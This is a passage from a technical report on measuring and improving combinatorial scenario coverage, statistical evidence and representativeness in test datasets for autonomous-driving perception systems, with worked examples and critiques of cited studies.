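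In another version, two of the nine values have weight 3 and the others have weight 1. The combination with three recordings includes both of the heavier values, so it needs 3 × 3 = 9 recordings. Over all combinations, the dataset has 5 of the 75 recordings needed. Coverage is therefore 1/15, or 6.7 percent, although the paper prints 1/13. With equal weights of 1, coverage was 11 percent.

A team that wants at least ten recordings of each pair might give every value a weight of 10, but multiplying the weights would then require 100 recordings of each pair and 1,000 of each triple. Cheng and colleagues also allow adding the weights in a cell or using the largest one. With the largest weight, the requirement stays at ten recordings for any k, which is easier to explain to a reviewer. The right weights depend on how many recordings the team needs to estimate performance in a condition.

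When weights are multiplied, giving a value a weight of zero removes every cell that includes that value, much as a constraint would. The team should therefore justify a zero weight in writing, as it would a constraint.

### Choosing k

With k = 1, the team only checks that each value occurs somewhere in the dataset. Chandra Shekar and Arab (2025), in *Safety-Centered Scenario Generation for Autonomous Vehicles*, use a measure of this kind for simulated encounters, such as a cyclist crossing in front of a car. In their paper, a scenario is a sequence of events. They divide the car's speed into 7 bins, the angle of approach into 8, the initial distance into 9, the speed of the pedestrian or cyclist into 5, and the time of appearance into 6. They report that more than 1,000 simulated runs covered all five quantities completely.

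Nine runs could have achieved the same result if each used a different distance bin and the other quantities cycled through their bins. Speed, angle and distance alone form 56 + 63 + 72 = 191 pairs of bins, and nine runs can cover at most 27 of them, three per run. A test set could therefore reach 100 percent coverage without ever combining the highest speed with the shortest distance.

The 1,024 runs in the paper may well have covered all the pairs, but the reported index is not enough to confirm this. The runs covered at most 7 percent of the 15,120 combinations of all five quantities. Because the index counts each quantity separately, a value close to 1 does not imply that the tests effectively explore the relevant combinations, although Chandra Shekar and Arab interpret it that way. They also calculate a second ratio for combinations they consider critical, such as high speed with little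 time before a collision, and report that the runs covered 87 percent of these. This figure is more informative because it counts combinations.

With k = 2, every pair has to occur, but three conditions may still never occur together. Consider three invented yes-or-no categories for a camera that has to cope with the reflection of headlights on a wet road:

| Image | Night | Wet road | Oncoming headlights |
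|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | No | No |
| 2 | No | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | Yes | No | Yes |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | No |

These four images cover all 12 pairs, so pair coverage is 100 percent. But no image shows oncoming headlights on a wet road at night, when reflections are likely to be worst.

The front-car detector described earlier has the same kind of gap. Its final dataset of 11 images covers all 69 possible pairs, but at most 11 of the 72 allowed combinations. Weather, lane shape and the presence of a car ahead have 12 combinations, so 11 images cannot include them all. Cheng and colleagues' tables list only two cloudy images, one with a straight lane and no car ahead, the other with a curvy lane and a car ahead. If those are the only cloudy images, the detector was never tested on the ordinary situation of following a car along a straight road under clouds.

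A larger k would find such gaps, but it also requires more images. Gladisch and colleagues used PICT, an open-source program that generates small sets of tests, on the intersection with the child. With the rule about reflections, it produced the following results:

| k | Cells to cover | Tests generated |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 321 | 21 |
| 3 | 2,217 | 73 |
| 4 | 9,866 | 210 |
| 5 | 29,600 | 544 |
| 6 | 60,704 | 1,224 |
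| 7 | 84,112 | 2,484 |
| 8 | 75,424 | 4,393 |

Covering all combinations would take 9,216 tests. Going from pairs to triples adds only 52 tests, which is practical if the team can generate images in a simulator. Adding tests is harder with real recordings, because the team may have to wait for the right weather and find the right road. The table also assumes one image per test, but estimating a useful error rate for any single condition requires many more.

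The usual argument for k = 2 comes from conventional software. Gladisch and colleagues cite case studies, including software for spacecraft and medicine, in which many errors depended on one setting or on two together. These are a good reason to start with pairs, but they are weak evidence about neural networks because none of them studied perception networks. A conventional program might fail because a rule about two settings is wrong. A network's confidence can fall a little with each added difficulty, so it may miss a pedestrian only when darkness, rain and distance come together. Counts of perception network failures by the number of conditions involved would help show whether testing pairs is enough.

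Pairwise coverage also has some regulatory support. *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) reports that guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency anticipates it for the parameters of an ODD. The guidance, which is for aircraft, requires both coverage of combinations and representativeness, meaning that the data follow the distribution prescribed for the ODD. A road dataset could have exactly one image in every cell and still contain far too many foggy nights compared with real traffic. Stefani and colleagues recommend checking the distribution first, because any recordings added to correct it also change which combinations are present.

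Some teams combine coverage for different values of k into a single figure. *WM-Cov* (2026), a framework for simulated driving tests, takes a weighted average of coverage for single categories and coverage for selected pairs. It includes pairs because driving failures often come from an interaction between the context and a vehicle's behaviour. A single figure is convenient, but it can hide the weaker part. With equal weights, 100 percent for single categories and 40 percent for pairs average to 70 percent, the same as 70 percent for both.

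It is clearer to report the values for k = 1 and k = 2 separately and to add triples where the team has a specific reason to expect trouble. For the camera in the invented example, the team could require all eight combinations of night, wet road and oncoming headlights without requiring every triple in the list. A hazard analysis can identify such groups. If the team can generate images cheaply, it might as well require all triples.

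### How hard the calculation is

For a small list, a program can write out every combination, delete the ones that break a constraint and count the rest. This takes almost no time for the 72 combinations of the motorway example. For long lists, Cheng and colleagues give three theoretical results:

| What the team calculates | Complexity |
|---|---|
| Coverage over all combinations, with constraints | #P-hard |
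| k-projection coverage for a fixed k, with constraints | In NP |
| k-projection coverage for a fixed k, without constraints | In P |

The first result means that the calculation is at least as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula, for which nobody knows an efficient general method. Only the denominator, the number of possible combinations, is hard to compute. Finding which combinations occur takes one pass through the dataset. Without constraints, the denominator is a simple product, but with many overlapping constraints, the program has to count the combinations that satisfy all of them.

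For k-projection coverage, the program doesn't need that total. It only has to check whether each cell appears in at least one allowed combination. Each check is in NP, the class of problems for which a proposed solution, here a combination, can be verified quickly. Finding such a combination can be slow in the worst case, but 20 categories with three values each need only 1,710 checks for k = 2. SAT solvers, programs that search for solutions to logical formulas, can do these checks.

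The checks are necessary because constraints can jointly make a cell impossible even if none of them excludes it alone. Suppose one constraint is that the road is always dry in a tunnel, and another is that rain always makes the road wet. Together they exclude rain in a tunnel. A program that deleted only the pairs excluded by individual constraints would leave this cell in the denominator, and the dataset could never reach 100 percent coverage.

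Without constraints, there is nothing to check, so for a fixed k the computation time grows only as a power of the number of categories, which is what P refers to. The tables still grow quickly as k increases. Twenty categories with three values each have 392,445 cells for k = 4 and almost 3.8 million for k = 5.

Computing time is unlikely to limit the team. On the intersection model with ten categories, PICT took less than a second to generate tests for k = 2, 3 or 4, and 11 seconds for k = 8. Measuring coverage takes less computation than generating tests, because the program doesn't have to choose the combinations. Labelling the recordings and obtaining images for the empty cells both take far longer.

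## Choosing which recordings to add

The empty cells in a coverage table show what a dataset lacks, but collecting a separate recording for each one would waste effort. Each recording fills a cell in every table, so a well-chosen scenario can fill empty cells in several tables at once.

Cheng and colleagues demonstrate this with six photographs of the A9 motorway near Munich. The categories are like those in the motorway example above, except that lane (inner, outer) and road surface (dry, wet) replace traffic and roadworks. The images again cover 32 of 57 pairs. The tool proposes adding a dry right-hand bend, seen from the inner lane on a cloudy night. Seven of that scenario's ten pairs are missing from the dataset, the most any single scenario could add, so the new image would raise pair coverage to 39 of 57, from 56 to 68 percent.

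### Finding the best next scenario

A program could simply try all 72 combinations for the A9, but not the billions that a longer list produces. Cheng and colleagues therefore write the search as a 0-1 integer programme, an optimization problem in which every variable is either 0 or 1 and every rule is a linear equation or inequality. Standard solvers can handle such problems. The programme has four parts:

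1. Each category value has a variable, which is 1 if the new scenario has that value. The A9 categories need 12 of these.
2. The variables for each category must add up to 1, so the scenario has exactly one weather, one lane and so on.
3. Each empty cell has a variable, which is 1 if the new scenario fills that cell. The A9 images leave 25 empty cells.
4. The solver maximizes the sum of the cell variables.

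An inequality connects each cell to its values. If the cell for cloudy nights is empty, the rule is

0 ≤ x<sub>cloudy</sub> + x<sub>night</sub> − 2y ≤ 1

where y is the cell's variable. If the scenario is both cloudy and at night, the two x variables add up to 2, and y has to be 1 to keep the result below 2. Otherwise they add up to 1 or 0, and y has to be 0 to keep the result from going negative. For larger groups, k replaces the 2 and k − 1 replaces the 1 on the right.

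After adding the new recording, the team marks the cells that the recording fills and runs the solver again. For twenty categories with three values each, the programme for pairs needs 60 value variables and at most 1,710 cell variables.

Constraints become extra inequalities. For example, x<sub>sunny</sub> + x<sub>night</sub> ≤ 1 rules out sunny nights. If a constraint is missing, the solver may propose a scenario nobody can record. The 57 cells for the A9 include rain on a dry road, which the team may consider impossible. If so, the team should add a constraint rather than just skip the proposal, so that the cell no longer counts.

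If each cell needs several recordings, the programme has a variable for every cell that still has too few. A cell that lacks five recordings counts the same as a cell that lacks one. Cheng and colleagues suggest changing the objective to favour scenarios with higher weights.

The programme also counts every recording as the same amount of work, which is wrong for real driving. The team has to wait for a dry, cloudy night to record the proposed A9 image, but once on the road it can change lanes and drive through several bends. One such drive could record both lanes with all three curvatures, and those images would cover 24 of the 57 cells, including any already full, compared with 10 for a single image. A team collecting real data should therefore plan whole drives rather than individual images.

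### Easy and hard cases

If the team only wants each individual value to occur (k = 1), it doesn't need a solver. Without constraints, the smallest number of new images equals the largest number of values missing from any one category. For example, if the dataset has no rain, fog or night images, one image of a rainy night and one of fog at any time of day are enough. Cheng and colleagues give a fast algorithm that adds one missing value from every incomplete category to each new scenario.

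For triples (k = 3), finding even one best scenario is hard. Cheng and colleagues prove that deciding whether a single new scenario can raise coverage to a given level is NP-hard, which means that a method that is fast in every case would also give fast methods for many problems that have no known ones. Their proof uses one of these problems, 3-SAT, which asks whether yes/no values can be chosen to make every clause in a list true. The clause "A or not B or C", for example, is false only if A is no, B is yes and C is no. For each clause, the proof adds a recording with the three values that make it false, which fills the cell for that combination. The recording's other categories get a value that does not count towards coverage. A scenario that fills a new cell in every table has to avoid all the filled cells, so it makes every clause true.

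This result concerns the worst case, and a solver may still be fast on a real list of categories. A more practical problem is that choosing the best scenario each time may not produce the smallest dataset. Suppose that, with the invented categories from the previous section (night, wet road and oncoming headlights), the dataset's only image shows a dry road by day without headlights. Any scenario with at least two of the three conditions fills three empty cells, the most that any scenario can fill. If the solver returns a wet road with headlights by day, two more images complete the pairs, and the dataset has four images in total. If it returns all three conditions together, six cells remain and no further scenario can fill more than two of them, so the dataset needs five images.

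The solver ranks both choices equally because it evaluates only one step ahead. Cheng and colleagues leave to future work a version that returns several scenarios at once. But the smallest dataset isn't necessarily the best. Here, only the five-image dataset includes all three conditions together, the case missing from the earlier example.

### The front-car detector

Cheng and colleagues tried the method on the front-car detector, using six categories described earlier. They started with five randomly captured images, and the tool generated six more, one at a time, until the dataset covered every pair except the second lane of a one-lane road, which is impossible.

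The plugin captured each proposed scenario in the driving simulator CARLA, either as a finished image or as a map giving the class of every pixel. A generative network then turned the map into a more realistic image. A team can therefore produce an image for an empty cell with little manual work. However, the paper reports only the rise in coverage, not whether the new images exposed any detector errors.

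### Planning and extending larger datasets

In 2020, Gladisch and colleagues applied combinatorial testing to the design of vision datasets. They described the driving conditions in a domain model, which is a set of categories, values and constraints that several experts can edit. They then passed the model to PICT, a test generator. Unlike Cheng and colleagues' method, PICT returns all the missing tests at once. For the child crossing at an intersection, eight existing tests covered 175 of the 321 pairs. PICT added 15 tests for a total of 23, compared with the 21 it generated without the existing tests.

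In a comparison with planned tests, a random set of 21 tests missed about 28.5 pairs, and a random set of 50 missed about 3. With 100 random tests, coverage was usually complete. Unplanned collection therefore works well at first, but the last few gaps take many more tests to fill. Ordinary driving would probably leave more gaps than these random draws, because conditions such as ice are rare on the road.

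A larger model described roads and lanes with 15 categories. It had 1.8 trillion combinations, but 420 tests covered all the pairs. Gladisch and colleagues then added road friction as a sixteenth category with four values. If all the existing tests had normal friction, PICT added 63 tests. When the researchers instead assigned friction at random to the 420 tests, nine of ten trials needed no additional tests, and the other needed one. It is therefore worth varying conditions that are not yet on the list whenever this takes no extra effort.

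Gladisch and colleagues also analysed two existing datasets. For Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes without detailed records of the conditions, they used the presence or absence of 34 labelled classes, such as buses and tunnels. The 2,307 training images covered 89.8 percent of the pairs and the 464 validation images 82.9 percent. An Audi dataset with 10,557 images and 38 classes reached 96.4 percent. These figures describe the contents of the images but not the weather or light. Some of the gaps were meaningless. For example, every Cityscapes image had the label for the visible part of the recording car, so PICT's proposals included images without it. Someone therefore has to check the proposals before the team collects anything.

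Later researchers have used combinations to compare datasets and select data. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) calculates the share of the test dataset's combinations that are missing from the training data. *Active Learning with Combinatorial Coverage* (2023) applies the same comparison to labelled and unlabelled data to decide what to label next. *Outline of an Independent Systematic Blackbox Test for ML-based Systems* (2024) selects test images for an object detector by covering groups of two, three or four values. It notes that the selection is not representative and resembles the training data less as the groups get larger.

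Two newer papers pursue goals other than coverage. *TestifAI* (2026) uses test results to predict how a network will respond to untested combinations of perturbations. *M³-Test* (2026), which studies systems that answer questions about images, judges a reduced set of tests by the failures it exposes rather than the inputs it covers.

### Collecting, simulating or altering

The missing recording may already be in the company's archive. *CLIPping the Limits* (Rigoll, Adolph and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that ranks images by their similarity to a written description and automatically chooses where to cut off the list. A team could search for "wet road at night" before sending out a car to record, though it should check the results as it would check automatic labels.

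If the archive has nothing suitable, a new drive makes sense for ordinary conditions that the team happened to miss, such as right-hand bends at night, but it is a poor way to record a child running into the road. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026), a review of 235 studies on the differences between simulation and reality, explains that simulation makes rare and dangerous situations repeatable and cheaper to test, but can also mislead. If the simulator is less demanding than reality, the tests miss real failures and create false confidence. If the simulator causes failures that would not happen on the road, engineers waste time on false alarms. False confidence is the greater danger when the result supports a decision to put a car on the road.

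Altering real recordings is a compromise. *Diffusion-guided Generalizable Enhancer for Urban Scene Reconstruction* (2026) reconstructs recorded streets so that engineers can remove, insert or move road users. Keeping part of the real scene may make the result more realistic. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) measured how closely camera input matched real images on a scale where 1 means identical. Pure simulation scored 0.21, and mixed reality, which combines real and virtual elements, scored 0.93. But altered copies of one street add no new streets to the dataset, and synthetic weather must be checked separately for realism.

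Scenario coverage counts all these images equally. A simulated foggy night fills the same cell as a real one, so the team should report coverage for real recordings alone as well as for the whole dataset.

### Does a synthetic image test the same thing?

A realistic appearance is not enough to justify adding a synthetic image to the test dataset. In *Instance-Level Safety-Aware Fidelity of Synthetic Data and Its Calibration*, Cheng, Stöckel and Zhao (2024) propose instead comparing the safety-relevant mistakes a detector makes on synthetic and real images. If the detector finds a nearby car in the synthetic image but misses it in a matching real one, the difference matters for safety. A difference for a very distant car may be harmless. However, their definition requires only one real image with the same safety-relevant result, so a synthetic image that the detector handles correctly could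 meet it even if the detector fails on many other real images of the same scenario.

*Digital Twin-Driven Real2Sim2Real* (2026) provides a direct comparison. The researchers rebuilt real drives from two South Korean districts in a simulator, then used a generative model to make the simulated images look more realistic. They ran three detectors, all trained on real images, on each version of the same scenes. The mAP scores, out of 100, were:

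| Detector | Real images | Simulated images | Simulated images made more realistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS3D | 52.2 | 24.8 | 32.0 |
| DETR3D | 53.4 | 30.8 | 37.0 |
| PETR | 60.4 | 31.1 | 35.5 |

The detectors kept 48 to 58 percent of their real-image score on the simulated images, and 59 to 69 percent on the more realistic simulated images. The reconstruction also misplaced the corners of objects by more than half a metre on average, so appearance does not explain the whole gap. PETR was clearly the best detector on real images, but DETR3D beat it on the more realistic simulated images, so a team relying on those would have picked the wrong detector.

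A low score on simulated rainy nights doesn't show that rain and darkness caused the problem, because the simulator itself may lower the score. To estimate that effect, the team should also simulate a condition for which it has real recordings. Suppose a detector scores 50 on real dry days, 30 on simulated dry days and 20 on simulated rainy nights. At most, the 10-point difference between the two simulated scores is evidence about rain and darkness, and only if the simulator lowers the score by the same amount in both conditions.

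Simulated scenes can also lack objects that confuse a detector. *Fixing the Twin, Not the Detector* (2026) describes roadside lidar detectors trained on simulated data. On real validation frames from one of the two benchmarks, two thirds of the confident pedestrian detections were on street clutter missing from the simulation. A test in the same simulation could not have revealed those false positives. Sensor modelling also matters. In *Synth It Like KITTI* (2025), a lidar detector trained on real data struggled to find vehicles in simple simulated point clouds, and more detailed sensor modelling helped.

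A network can produce matching outputs for a real image and a generated one while depending on different parts of the scene. Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception*, compared real KITTI images with generated versions of the same scenes. For each image, they searched for a small change that would shift a network's output by a set amount, and used the changed pixels to map what the output depended on. They tested three networks, one for steering and two that mark the drivable area and the lane lines. On 60 pairs from scenes that the image generators had not trained on, agreement between the outputs was almost uncorrelated with agreement between the maps, with correlations between −0.07 and −0.02.

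In the main test of 96 pairs, the generator with the best agreement on drivable area was one whose images the researchers had classed as failures. The evidence comes from a few scenes, and for two of the three networks the ranking of the generators depended on how the researchers computed the maps. This result is a good reason not to rely on matching outputs alone, but it doesn't show how often a synthetic test would lead to the wrong decision.

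A team can check this for its own component by recording real versions of some simulated scenarios and comparing which objects the component misses in each version. If the misses differ, the team should not count the simulated images towards the coverage it relies on. If they match, the team has some evidence for using the simulator in similar conditions, but less for conditions it has no real recordings of, which might include ice at night.

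## Deciding whether each condition has enough recordings

A dataset can fill every cell of the pair tables and still provide little evidence about most conditions. With weight 1, a single image of a pedestrian on a rainy night fills the cell for rain and night. If the detector finds that pedestrian, its measured miss rate for rainy nights is 0 percent. But a detector that misses half the pedestrians on rainy nights would get the same result half the time.

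### From a clean result to an upper bound

To judge a result without misses, the team can work out how high the true miss rate could plausibly be. If the detector misses a share p of pedestrians in some condition and the images are independent, the chance of no misses in n images is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5 percent:

p = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/n</sup>

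For one image, the bound is 95 percent, because even a detector that misses 95 percent of pedestrians finds a single one 5 percent of the time. For larger numbers, the bound is close to 3/n, a shortcut called the rule of three. A single miss raises it considerably:

| Independent images | Upper bound with no misses | Upper bound with one miss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 100% |
| 10 | 26% | 39% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 15% |
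| 100 | 3.0% | 4.7% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% |

The requirements for SMIRK, the emergency braking system described earlier, allow a false negative rate of at most 7 percent within 50 metres. To show that the detector meets this limit in one condition, the team needs at least 42 independent images if the detector finds every pedestrian, and 66 if it misses one. In the extended pedestrian example, covering every pair took at least 12 images. To show that the detector meets the limit for every pair, the team needs at least 504 images.

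Each bound also has up to a 5 percent chance of being too low. Patel and Jung (2026) point out in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* that if a safety argument relies on several such results at once, the team has to divide the 5 percent by the number of results. Dividing it this way for all 118 pairs in the pedestrian example raises the requirement from 42 to 108 images per pair.

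### Why video frames are not separate evidence

The calculation assumes that results on different images are independent. Consecutive video frames violate this assumption. In nuScenes, a public driving dataset, scenes last about 20 seconds and labelled frames are half a second apart. Consecutive frames therefore show the same objects from nearly the same position, so if the detector misses a pedestrian in a dark coat in one frame, it will probably miss the same person in the next.

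Whether frames or scenes are treated as independent makes a large difference to the bound. The part of nuScenes that Patel and Jung used has 968 daytime frames labelled as rain, but they come from only 24 scenes. If a detector missed nothing in these frames, the upper bound on its miss rate would be 0.3 percent with frames as the independent units and 12 percent with scenes. The scene-based bound applies to the average of the scenes' individual miss rates.

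Patel and Jung tested whether lidar detectors kept their share of false detections below various limits when the distance, weather or dataset changed. Of 240 test outcomes, 168 were conclusive when they counted frames, but only 5 were when they counted whole recordings. To show that the share stayed below 1 percent, they would have needed at least 299 independent recordings per condition to choose the detector's uncertainty threshold and another 368 to test it. The nuScenes part had 150 scenes across all conditions.

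The problem also arises outside driving. *RipBench* (2026), a benchmark for detecting dangerous currents in videos of the sea, treats its 71 test videos as the sample size because models tend to succeed or fail on whole videos.

Counting a whole recording as one image may be too strict. A standard approximation in survey statistics counts m frames as m/(1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones, where ρ is the correlation between the results on two frames of the same recording. With a correlation of 0.5, the 40 frames of a nuScenes scene count as about two. If the team has not estimated the correlation, counting recordings is safer, but even that can overcount because several nuScenes scenes may come from the same drive, with the same vehicle and weather.

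Correlated errors are also more dangerous than independent ones. If a detector misses 10 percent of frames independently, the chance that it misses ten particular frames in a row is one in ten billion, but such runs can be common if the misses cluster. *The missing link* (2021), which develops a safety argument for perception, describes how repeated errors in locating an oncoming vehicle can cause a wrong speed estimate and then a dangerous left turn. *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis* (2020) recommends assuming that successive overestimates of distance are positively dependent unless there are strong arguments otherwise. The team should therefore report the longest runs of misses as well as the miss rate.

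### Adding required counts to coverage

The team can include these numbers in the coverage formula from the earlier section by using weights above 1. If it gives every value a weight of 42 and uses the largest weight in each cell, every pair needs 42 recordings. The invented motorway dataset then needs 57 × 42 = 2,394 entries in its pair tables. Its six images provide 60 entries, so coverage falls from 56 to 2.5 percent. The team should count separate recordings, because otherwise one long video could fill a cell by itself.

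The percentage can still hide a shortage. A dataset with 21 recordings in every cell has 50 percent coverage, but no condition has enough recordings, and the best possible bound is 13 percent everywhere. A dataset with 42 recordings in half the cells and none in the rest also has 50 percent coverage, but half the conditions meet the requirement and the others have no evidence. It helps to report how many cells are empty and how many meet the requirement.

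In the formula from Cheng and colleagues, a high weight for a condition can mean that the team needs more recordings for a reliable estimate, or that it considers errors in that condition especially serious. The team should note which reason applies, because it can calculate the required number of recordings only in the first case.

### Presence, mix and danger

People often call a dataset "representative" when they mean that it includes every condition. In fact, there are three separate questions. Coverage concerns whether each condition is present, representativeness concerns whether the mix of conditions matches the road, and risk weighting concerns whether dangerous conditions receive extra attention. In an invented example, a team has 200 independent images with one pedestrian each and considers rebalancing them:

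| Condition | Share of driving | Original images | Rebalanced images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry day | 65% | 130 | 50 |
| Dry night | 22% | 44 | 50 |
| Rainy day | 10% | 20 | 50 |
| Rainy night | 3% | 6 | 50 |

The original dataset covers all four conditions and matches the road's mix of conditions exactly. But even if the detector finds all six pedestrians on rainy nights, its miss rate there could be as high as 39 percent. If rainy nights are the most dangerous condition, the dataset has too few recordings of the condition that matters most. The rebalanced dataset has enough images to show a miss rate below 7 percent in each condition if the detector misses no pedestrians, but its mix of conditions is far from the road's.

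The team can meet both aims by correcting the mix afterwards. Suppose the detector misses 1, 2, 2 and 10 pedestrians in the four rebalanced groups, in the order of the table. The overall miss rate in the dataset is then 15 out of 200, or 7.5 percent. Multiplying each group's miss rate by its share of driving and adding the results gives an estimate of about 3.2 percent for the road. Patel and Jung recommend a similar separation, using extra recordings of a rare condition as evidence about that condition even though they distort the overall average. The correction works only if the images in each group resemble what the vehicle will encounter in those conditions.

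Risk also depends on the harm a miss can cause. In the example, rainy nights account for 3 percent of driving but 19 percent of the expected misses. If a miss on a rainy night is five times as likely to cause a collision as a miss in other conditions, rainy nights account for more than half of the expected collisions. A team could use this estimate to decide where to set a stricter limit on the miss rate, which requires more recordings. The factor of five has to come from accident data or an analysis of the vehicle, since the dataset can't provide it.

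### Measuring the mix when road data are scarce

A team comparing a dataset's mix of conditions with the road's can only estimate the road's mix. *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues, 2025) proposes a measure that accounts for this uncertainty. It compares a scenario suite (a set of test scenarios) with the conditions the vehicle will meet within its ODD, using full combinations of values, such as rain in a city at night.

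Their main measure is the total variation distance:

D = ½ Σ |π<sub>i</sub> − θ<sub>i</sub>|

Here π<sub>i</sub> is the share of combination i in the dataset and θ<sub>i</sub> is its share on the road. The distance is 0 if the two mixes are identical and 1 if they have no combination in common. It is 0 for the original dataset above and 0.40 for the rebalanced one, so the share of any group of conditions in the rebalanced dataset differs from its share on the road by at most 40 percentage points. The difference is largest for dry days, which make up 65 percent of driving but 25 percent of the images.

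A small distance doesn't guarantee that every condition is present. A dataset with 13 dry days, 5 dry nights, 2 rainy days and no rainy nights has a distance of only 0.03.

If road data are scarce, some combinations may never appear in them. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues therefore start from a prior, an estimate made before looking at the observations. It can come from traffic surveys, weather records or experts. They then combine it with the observed counts:

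estimated share = (s × prior share + observed count) / (s + total observations)

The number s is the strength of the prior, which determines how many observations the prior counts as. The model is a Dirichlet distribution, a standard choice for unknown shares that add up to 1. Because nobody knows the right strength, the result is calculated for a range of values of s and reported as an interval.

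Suppose weather records suggest that rainy nights make up 3 percent of driving, but a team has observed 40 independent drives, none of them on a rainy night. The estimated share is 0.3 percent with a prior strength of 5 and 1 percent with a strength of 20. Both estimates are rightly above zero, but the interval between them is too narrow. It excludes the 3 percent from the weather records, although 40 drives would include no rainy night about 30 percent of the time if that figure were right. Varying the strength shows how much the estimate depends on trust in the prior, but not how much it could vary by chance in a small sample. The full method would widen the interval because it can also vary the prior shares and gives a whole distribution for the true shares.

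The paper's own example has five categories (weather, road type, time of day, traffic and speed) with two values each, which gives 32 combinations. The researchers generated 1,600 scenarios and gave extra weight to difficult conditions, such as a factor of 1.4 for adverse weather and 1.25 for night. They report a distance between 0.001 and 0.005 for prior strengths between 5 and 20, and conclude that the suite is highly representative.

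That conclusion is doubtful. With the probabilities and factors in the paper, the distance between the suite and the prior road mix is about 0.11, more than twenty times the highest reported value. The paper gives no separate road counts, and the reported distance grows almost in proportion to the prior strength, as it would if the suite's own 1,600 counts were used as the road observations. The calculation would then mostly compare the suite with itself. The formula is still useful, but the example is not evidence that oversampling difficult conditions barely changes the mix. A team using the measure needs road data that it did not use to build the test dataset.

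### Whether the recordings fit the list, and the list the recordings

All these calculations take the list of conditions as given, but *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database* (De Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp, 2024) also provides a way to check the list. Type I coverage measures how much of the ODD the collected scenarios cover, and Type II coverage measures how much of the driving data the scenario list covers. A low Type I figure usually means more recordings are needed, whereas a low Type II figure may mean that the list lacks something the vehicle has already recorded.

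In their work, a scenario is a sequence of events, such as another car cutting in. They used HighD, a set of drone recordings from German motorways, and treated each of about 110,000 vehicles in turn as the automated one. A program then searched the data for ten types of scenario.

For Type I coverage, they combined the ten types with 18 tags, such as "truck" or "vehicle alongside in the left lane", to make 180 cells that each need n scenarios. As in the weighted formula, scenarios beyond n in a cell do not count. With n = 10, coverage was 100 percent. With n = 100, it was still 96.6 percent, although the counts in the paper show that nine cells fell short, one of them with only 12 scenarios. These counts overstate the evidence, since one lane change can appear in the data of several neighbouring vehicles. The 18 tags do not include weather or light, so even 100 percent coverage provides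 no evidence about rain.

De Gelder and colleagues measured Type II coverage in several ways. The simplest was the share of moments in the data that belong to at least one scenario on the list. This share was about 75 percent, because in the remaining moments no other vehicle fitted any of the ten descriptions. Adding the scenario "no vehicle ahead" would raise it to 100 percent. They also calculated the share of nearby vehicles that play a main part in at least one scenario. This was 100 percent for vehicles up to 10 metres ahead in the same lane, but it fell when they included neighbouring lanes. Vehicles two lanes away never played a main part.

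A team can easily raise Type II coverage by making the scenario list vaguer. De Gelder and colleagues note that "driving on a motorway" and "driving on another road" would together cover every moment. Falsely detected scenarios also raise the figure, and missed scenarios lower it. The uncovered moments are therefore more useful than the percentage, because someone can watch them and decide whether the list needs a new entry.

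The same check works for the static categories in a perception test. Labellers can choose "none of these" when no value fits, and the team can then review those images. If labellers must choose a listed value, the data won't show that the list is missing one.

### Relations between objects

Static categories describe what is in an image but usually not how the objects relate. An image of a pedestrian standing in front of a parked van gets the same labels, "pedestrian" and "parked vehicle", as an image of a pedestrian stepping out from behind it. The team could add a category for partly hidden pedestrians, but with many objects it would need a category for every relation between every pair, and the number of objects changes from image to image.

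Mühlenstädt and Bause (2026), in *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving*, describe each traffic scene as a graph instead. In a graph, points called nodes stand for objects, and lines called edges connect related ones. The method works as follows:

1. A map graph records which lanes follow each other, run side by side or run in opposite directions.
2. A program places each road user on a lane and looks for a path through the map graph to every other road user nearby. The path determines whether one vehicle is ahead of the other, in a neighbouring lane or in oncoming traffic.
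3. The program builds the scene graph from these relations and leaves out redundant ones. If three cars drive in a row, it connects each to the next but does not connect the first to the last.
4. It checks whether the scene contains any of 18 small patterns, such as a car with one vehicle ahead and another alongside. Other road users may be present too.

This last check, called subgraph isomorphism, is hard for large graphs, but traffic scenes are small enough.

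Mühlenstädt and Bause compared 17,000 real scenes from Argoverse 2.0, a dataset from six American cities, with 2,050 scenes from the CARLA simulator. A vehicle left the lane ahead at an intersection in 8.2 percent of the real scenes but only 0.3 percent (about six) of the simulated ones. Simple following was more common in the simulated scenes (42.3 percent) than in the real ones (31.8 percent). Some patterns were present in both datasets but at different speeds. For example, the simulation had few neighbouring vehicles travelling at 12 to 15 metres per second. A list of separate categories for vehicles, intersections and lanes could have missed these differences.

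The 18 patterns covered 62 percent of the road users in the two datasets. The rest fit no pattern, which is a Type II gap in de Gelder's sense. To depend less on a list of patterns, Mühlenstädt and Bause also trained a neural network to turn each graph into 192 numbers, so that similar scenes have similar numbers. A team could then look for real scenes that have no similar simulated scene. The paper shows plots and matching pairs of scenes but gives no coverage value from this method. The training also treats a scene as equivalent to a copy with some relations removed, which could hide a relation that matters for safety.

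Braat, Buermann and colleagues (2025), in *What Did I Learn?*, combined scene graphs with required counts. They searched graphs of driving in Boston and Singapore for nine patterns, such as approaching an intersection, and counted how often each combination of patterns occurred. About 2 percent of the Boston scenes and 3 percent of the Singapore scenes matched no pattern, including one in which the car seemed to be in a car park. They then calculated a score that rises with the number of similar training scenes and falls with the scene's complexity, because they assumed that complex scenes need more training examples.

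Higher scores went with smaller errors in a path-planning network trained in Singapore and tested in Boston, but the correlations were only about −0.1, so the score explained about 1 percent of the variation. This test concerned training data and planning, so it does not directly measure how useful scene counts are in a perception test. But the weak correlation is a reason not to treat the number of similar scenes as a substitute for measured performance.

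### Changes over time

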